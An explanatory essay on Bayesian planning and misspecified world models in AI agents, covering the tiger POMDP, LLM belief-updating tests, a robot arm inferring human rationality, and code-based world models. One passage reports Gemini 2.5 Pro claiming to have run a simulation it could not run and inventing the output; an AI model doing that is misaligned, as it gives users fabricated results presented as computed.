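A model's errors matter more when an agent uses it to compare many plans. Suppose an agent scores 100 plans that are all worth nothing, and the errors in its scores have a standard deviation of $1,000. The highest-scoring plan will seem to be worth about $2,500 on average, because the agent picks the plan it overestimates most. A Bayesian agent with the right prior avoids this, since its estimates already allow for such errors. But a fitted model can pass every check on past data and still be badly wrong about the unusual plan that scores highest.

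The agent's choices also determine what data it gets. Say it can run the web service on either of two servers. It knows that server A fails on 10% of days. Server B fails on only 5%, but the agent doesn't know this, so it tries B for three days and judges it by the share of days with a failure. If B fails at least once in those three days, which has a 14% chance of happening, it will look worse than A, and the agent will go back to A for good. Later checks won't reveal the mistake, because all the new data will come from A.

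### Listening before opening a door

The standard mathematical description of these problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The world is in a hidden state s. An action a moves it to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), earns a reward, and produces an observation o with probability Z(o | s′, a). Since the agent can't see the state, it keeps a belief state b, which gives a probability to every state the world might be in. After each action and observation, it updates by Bayes' rule:

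b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | s′, a) Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s),

where the sum runs over the old states s. Planning means finding a rule that picks an action for every belief state and earns the highest expected total reward.

Curtis, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation*, illustrate this with a textbook problem. One of two doors hides a tiger and the other hides treasure. The agent can open a door or listen, and listening points to the tiger's real door 85% of the time. Suppose the treasure is worth $10, the tiger costs $100, and each listen costs $1. The agent's belief depends only on how many more times it has heard the tiger behind one door than behind the other:

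| Lead of one door over the other | Credence that the tiger is there | Expected value of opening the other door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −$45.00 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −$6.50 |
| 2 | 0.970 | $6.68 |
| 3 | 0.995 | $9.40 |

With a lead of two, opening the door has a positive expected value, but listening again is better, with an expected value of $7.84. Another listen has an 83% chance of raising the lead to three, and if it lowers the lead, the agent can listen again. With a lead of three, the agent should open the door, because a listen costs a dollar and even certainty would add only 60 cents. An agent that follows this rule listens about four times and gains $5.16 on average.

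This assumes that each listen is independently right 85% of the time. If an echo makes the agent hear the same thing every time, three listens give it no more information than one. The agent still reaches a credence of 0.995, but it meets the tiger 15% of the time and loses $9.50 on average.

### Choosing experiments and learning from them

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested how well language models choose experiments and update their beliefs. In their main test, ProteinWorld, an agent has to identify a protein from eight invented candidates. In each of six rounds, it picks one of six experiments, sees the result, and assigns a probability to every candidate. The prompt specifies the prior, the distribution of each protein's hidden attributes, and how each experiment's results depend on those attributes.

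The researchers compared each agent with two exact Bayesian calculations. The first used the agent's own experiments to calculate what it should have believed after each result, which isolates errors in updating. In the second, another agent updated exactly and chose its own experiments. The difference between the probabilities that the two agents gave to the correct protein measures the effect of the errors.

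The rival always chose the experiment with the highest expected information gain,

EIG = H(current beliefs) − E[H(beliefs after the result)],

where H = −Σ p log₂ p is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. This is a sensible rule when all the experiments are cheap and harmless. In the tiger problem it would be a terrible one, because opening a door gives a full bit of information about where the tiger is, and listening gives only 0.39.

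The second test was the game Twenty Questions, with an animal to guess. Nobody has an exact model of how likely a "yes" is for every question and animal, so Filbry and colleagues used the language model's own probabilities for single answers and tested whether it combined them correctly.

Five open-weight models first did both tests without writing out any reasoning, and all were at least 30 percentage points behind the exact agent in each. The newer models often picked the most likely protein but misjudged its probability. In one small example, Google's Gemma 4 31B gave two proteins probabilities of 0.64 and 0.36, when the correct figures were 0.97 and 0.03.

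With reasoning on, it got 0.97 and 0.03. Reasoning closed most of the gap for the three models that supported it, and Gemma 4 31B matched the exact agent throughout the simpler version of ProteinWorld. It was also mostly consistent over the first ten questions of Twenty Questions. The remaining errors in ProteinWorld were mainly arithmetic mistakes or answers cut short, and the models wasted thousands of tokens rechecking correct results.

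In the harder version of ProteinWorld, no formula gives the probability of a result, so the agent has to estimate it by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this without a hint. When it had no way to run code, though, it wrote as if it had run a simulation and invented the output. Told not to simulate, it made crude approximations instead. The table shows its answers for an example with four proteins:

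| Protein | Exact | With code | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36% | 37% | 10% | 55% |
| Glycorectin | 22% | 21% | 1% | 45% |
| Luminase | 16% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 27% | 85% | 0% |

The two zeros are especially harmful because updating can never raise them. Using code, Gemini drew a million samples for each protein and came very close to the exact answers, and it matched the exact agent over the whole test. Its credences were best when they came from an explicit program, which others could rerun.

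Filbry and colleagues also tested coherence with 30 sets of questions about future events. Each set covered one event in two wordings, an event and its negation, or a series of rising thresholds. When the questions in a set were asked in separate conversations, more than half of the sets were incoherent for almost every combination of model and question type. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026, but an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. When the questions were asked in a single conversation, Gemini was incoherent on 10% of the sets and Gemma 4 31B on one of the 30. These counts include every inconsistency, however small, so they don't measure how much a bettor could win.

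Andrews and Sarkar found the same contrast with stock returns. The contrast matters more for an agent, because its project may run over many conversations. Filbry and colleagues suggest keeping an explicit record of the agent's beliefs, so that they carry over from one conversation to the next and people can inspect them.

Some earlier systems hardly rely on the language model to hold beliefs. In Twenty Questions, BED-LLM uses the model only to estimate how likely each answer is for each animal, and ordinary code does the remaining computation. This method helped older models, but Filbry and colleagues found that current open-weight reasoning models play the game about as well without it.

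ProteinWorld supplies the true model of the world, and Twenty Questions measures the language model against its own probabilities, so neither test involves a wrong model of the world. An agent could score perfectly on both and still be misled by an echo.

### A robot that notices what it can't explain

Robots that learn what people want often have the wrong hypotheses, because their designers can't list everything a person might care about. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) gave a robot arm a way to notice this. The arm carries a cup of coffee and knows about three features of its path: how efficient it is, how close it stays to the table, and how well it avoids a laptop. A set of weights θ says how much the person cares about each feature, and C_θ is the resulting cost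 of a path. The robot assumes that people tend to choose cheap paths:

P(path | θ, β) = e^(−β C_θ(path)) / Σ e^(−β C_θ(other path)),

where the sum runs over all the paths the person could have chosen, including the actual one. If β is 0, every path is equally probable. The larger β is, the more reliably the person picks the cheapest.

Designers usually fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues had the robot infer it together with the weights:

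b′(θ, β) ∝ P(path | θ, β) b(θ, β).

They also kept the weights at a fixed overall length, since doubling every weight would otherwise have the same effect as doubling β. If the person's path makes sense under some θ, the robot ends up with a high β for that θ. If it makes sense under none, β is low for all of them.

A made-up example with four paths shows the effect. If the person wants the cup near the table, path A has a penalty of 0 and the others have a penalty of 1. If they want it away from the laptop, the penalty is 0 for B, 0.6 for C, and 1 for A and D. The person takes C because it keeps the coffee away from their clothes, which isn't one of the robot's features. With β fixed at 5 and equal priors on the two goals, the robot assigns 88% probability to the laptop goal. If the robot instead starts with β equally likely to be 0 or 5, it ends up assigning 90% probability to β being 0,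 and only 54% to the laptop goal.

The robot can then stop and ask for help whenever the most probable β is below some threshold for every θ. If it gets only occasional nudges during a task, it can instead ignore those that give such low values of β.

β = 0 acts as a "none of the above" hypothesis, which predicts that people move at random, so the agent can use Bayes' rule to do the checking. But people with an unfamiliar goal don't move at random, and a careful person with such a goal can look much like a clumsy person with a familiar one.

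Bobu and colleagues tested the idea on demonstrations from 12 people, who guided the arm by hand. When they asked people to avoid the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right weights with a high β. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their bodies, β was correctly low for all the weights. Then they changed the starting position, and some of the people avoiding their bodies happened to avoid the laptop as well. From one of these demonstrations, the robot inferred with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered. Its confidence was lower with all 12 demonstrations, because other people had moved the arm straight past the laptop.

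Inferring β and θ together is too slow while the arm is moving. For corrections during a task, the robot therefore estimates β from the person's effort:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)).

Here u is the push the person gave, u\* is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the weight on effort. If the person pushes the cup straight down towards the table, almost no effort is wasted and β̂ is large. But if they twist the cup upright and lower it slightly by accident, they use far more effort than the lowering needed, so β̂ is small and the robot learns little from the push.

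Twelve participants in a user study corrected the arm in four tasks, both with β fixed and with β estimated. The arm carried the cup too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in the other two. The robot had the relevant feature in only one task of each pair. When it lacked the feature, estimating β brought its path significantly closer to the one participants were trying to teach (p = 0.001), and its weights shifted less. When it had the feature, the two methods did equally well.

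Participants' ratings of the methods differed significantly on whether the robot had changed things it should have left alone, but not on whether it had understood or completed the task. The second result is unsurprising, because a robot that ignores a confusing push still doesn't know what the person wanted. In 2021, Bobu and other colleagues addressed this problem by letting people teach the robot the missing feature. The person moves the arm from places where the feature is strong to places where it is absent, and the robot fits a small neural network to those movements.

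### Wrong models of how people choose

Bobu's robot can assign low confidence to its list of goals, but it still relies on an assumption about how people act on their goals. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone can't show how people act on their goals. Anything a person does is consistent with their being perfectly rational and wanting exactly that, or perfectly perverse and wanting the opposite. Preferring simple hypotheses doesn't rule out either explanation, because both are about as simple as the true one, or simpler.

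Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan showed in 2022 that a small error in the model of human choice can, in the worst case, make the inferred goals arbitrarily wrong. They also found conditions under which the error in the inferred goals stays in proportion to the error in the model. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate showed in 2023 that inference with the formula above is robust to a wrong value of β, but not to a wrong assumption about how much people discount the future or what their actions lead to.

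Suppose someone eats at a nearby café every day because the bridge to a better one is closed. An assistant that thinks the bridge is open will infer that they prefer the nearby café's food. It will still predict their lunches correctly, so it will pass any check that compares its predictions with their choices. The mistake will become apparent only when the assistant acts on the inferred preference, for example by ordering them a delivery from the nearby café.

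### World models written as programs

Agents that plan with fitted models increasingly write those models as programs. Such a model, called a world model, predicts the state that will follow an action. If a language model makes each prediction itself, errors accumulate. With a 5% chance of a mistake per step, it gets 20 steps in a row right only 36% of the time. It can instead write a program once to make the predictions. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models for language-model agents, notes that people can then inspect, replay and verify the program separately from the language model that wrote it.

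Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, compared the two approaches on three small simulated worlds, such as a software team's backlog of work. The programs predicted all 24 test sequences of 20 steps exactly, while a language model predicting step by step got none entirely right. Planning with the programs also worked better. But the researchers had supplied the rules of each world in words, so the agents didn't have to discover them. And when a small model with 3 billion parameters wrote the programs, every program passed the researchers' acceptance tests, though none was fully correct.

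The agent in *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) learns the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it. It starts with general concepts such as "move to" and has a language model write Python code for what each action does in that game. When a plan fails, the agent explores further and has the language model correct the code using a record of the new moves.

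Curtis and colleagues extended the approach to hidden states. In their method, a language model writes four short probabilistic programs that describe how the world starts, how actions change it, what the agent observes and what earns a reward. The agent uses these programs to plan over a belief state. In simulated tasks, the method did at least as well as the alternatives, including asking the language model for each action directly. A real robot using the method learned from ten demonstrations that an apple was always on a certain type of furniture, which shortened its search.

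Curtis and colleagues judged each program by coverage, the share of recorded steps to which it gives a probability above zero. The language model then repaired programs using the steps they had failed to cover. Vague programs can score well on this check, and Curtis and colleagues say that some of theirs were too vague.

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent whose models must pass a stricter check. The agent plays ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games without instructions, where the player must work out what the actions do and what the goal is. It writes a Python model of each game and replays all its past moves in the model, which must reproduce every recorded screen exactly. A separate program can carry out a plan one move at a time and stop as soon as the real screen differs from the predicted one. With GPT-5.5, the agent completed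 15 of the 25 public games.

In a follow-up, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification...?* (Rodionov, 2026), he tested which parts of the design helped. One version of the agent only had to keep notes in words. The next also had to maintain a program, another had to simplify it regularly, and the last had to test it by replay as well. All of them could write temporary code. The scores are out of 100 and reward completing levels in few moves:

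| Model and reasoning effort | Notes only | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34 | 34 | 31 | 39 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 41 | 45 | 53 | 54 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 59 | 51 | 58 | 66 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 73 | 70 | 73 | 75 |

The version with replay tests came first in every row, sometimes narrowly, but used about two to three times as many tokens as the one with notes. Maintaining a program without testing it helped in only one row. Rodionov ran each combination once, and the version with replay tests also came with ready-made templates, so the tests may not explain all of the improvement. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest effort, completed every level with either notes or a tested program. It scored 96 with notes and 99 with the program, which cost more than three times as much. The games were already public when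 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, so they may have been in its training data, and Rodionov warns that the result may not carry over to the benchmark's private games.

Passing the replay tests didn't always help. In one game, the GPT-5.5 agent with a tested program scored 5, while the version that simplified its program but didn't test it scored 100. Rodionov blames tunnel vision, where an agent keeps working on a mistaken idea of the game.

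*OPINE-World* (2026) combines both designs in one agent for the same games. The agent keeps Bayesian beliefs about what each action does to each type of object, and explores where those beliefs are most uncertain. A program then makes the predictions. The agent solved 80% of the public games.

### Actions that can't be undone

Replaying old moves tests a program only in situations the agent has already been in. Curtis and colleagues also tried a version of their agent that learned from the demonstrations but never from its own experience. It ran into lava because none of the demonstrations had shown that lava is deadly. The full version could learn this by dying, which is acceptable in a simulated grid. But Rodionov notes that a real action may change the world irreversibly, so an agent can't use trial and error as its main test.

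Credences can help when an agent's data fit more than one model. Suppose two programs reproduce all of the data equally well, but red squares are harmless in the first and destroy the agent in the second. Crossing a red square saves $1, and being destroyed costs $1,000. An agent that plans with only the first program crosses. An agent that assigns credence to both crosses only if its credence in the second is below about 0.1%. If that credence is 1%, the agent expects to lose $9 by crossing. LawZero's proposed guardrail relies on similar reasoning.

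The 1% comes entirely from the prior, since the two programs fit the data equally well. An agent that started at 0.05% would cross, and nobody could show beforehand that 0.05% was a worse starting value than 1%. Establishing from experience that the risk was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 safe crossings.

An agent with the wrong hypotheses may also see no reason to check them. In the tiger problem, the agent could easily detect the echo before opening a door. Its model gives 20 identical sounds in a row a probability of only about 4%, so $20 worth of listening would cast serious doubt on the model. But the agent uses that same model to calculate the value of listening. After three identical sounds it is 99.5% sure where the tiger is, so it calculates that the other 17 aren't worth the money. Good's theorem covers only free information, so it gives the agent no reason to pay for a test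 of its assumptions. The designers would have to require the test, or give the agent some credence in echoes from the start.

If the agent checks its model only after acting, it may discover the error too late. Over ten rounds with the echo, it would hear three matching sounds every time, which has a probability of 0.8% under its model. Checking those ten rounds would expose the problem, but there is an 80% chance that the agent would have met the tiger by then.

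Designers can also make agents rely less on guesses. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared cautious agents, which plan using only what they have observed, with committed agents, which fill the gaps with assumptions and plan all the way to the goal. Both solved similar numbers of problems. The cautious agents usually had far fewer failed attempts, but when the committed agents had useful statistics about the hidden facts, they needed about 40% fewer calls to the language model.

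In those statistics, for example, one room was directly east of another 86% of the time. Agents that translated the problem into a formal planning language treated such relations almost as facts. A plan that relied on five of them would work only 47% of the time if they were independent. In these tests, a failed move only produced an error message. Huang and colleagues recommend the cautious approach where the stakes are high and the surroundings unfamiliar.

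Caution is harder to define when waiting can also do permanent damage. Suppose a disk is filling up at night, and the agent in charge of the web service can either delete what look like old log files or wait for an engineer. Deleting the files may destroy information that somebody needs, while waiting may cause the service to lose new data. If the agent has no record of either outcome to test a model against, it has to compare credences that nobody has been able to check.
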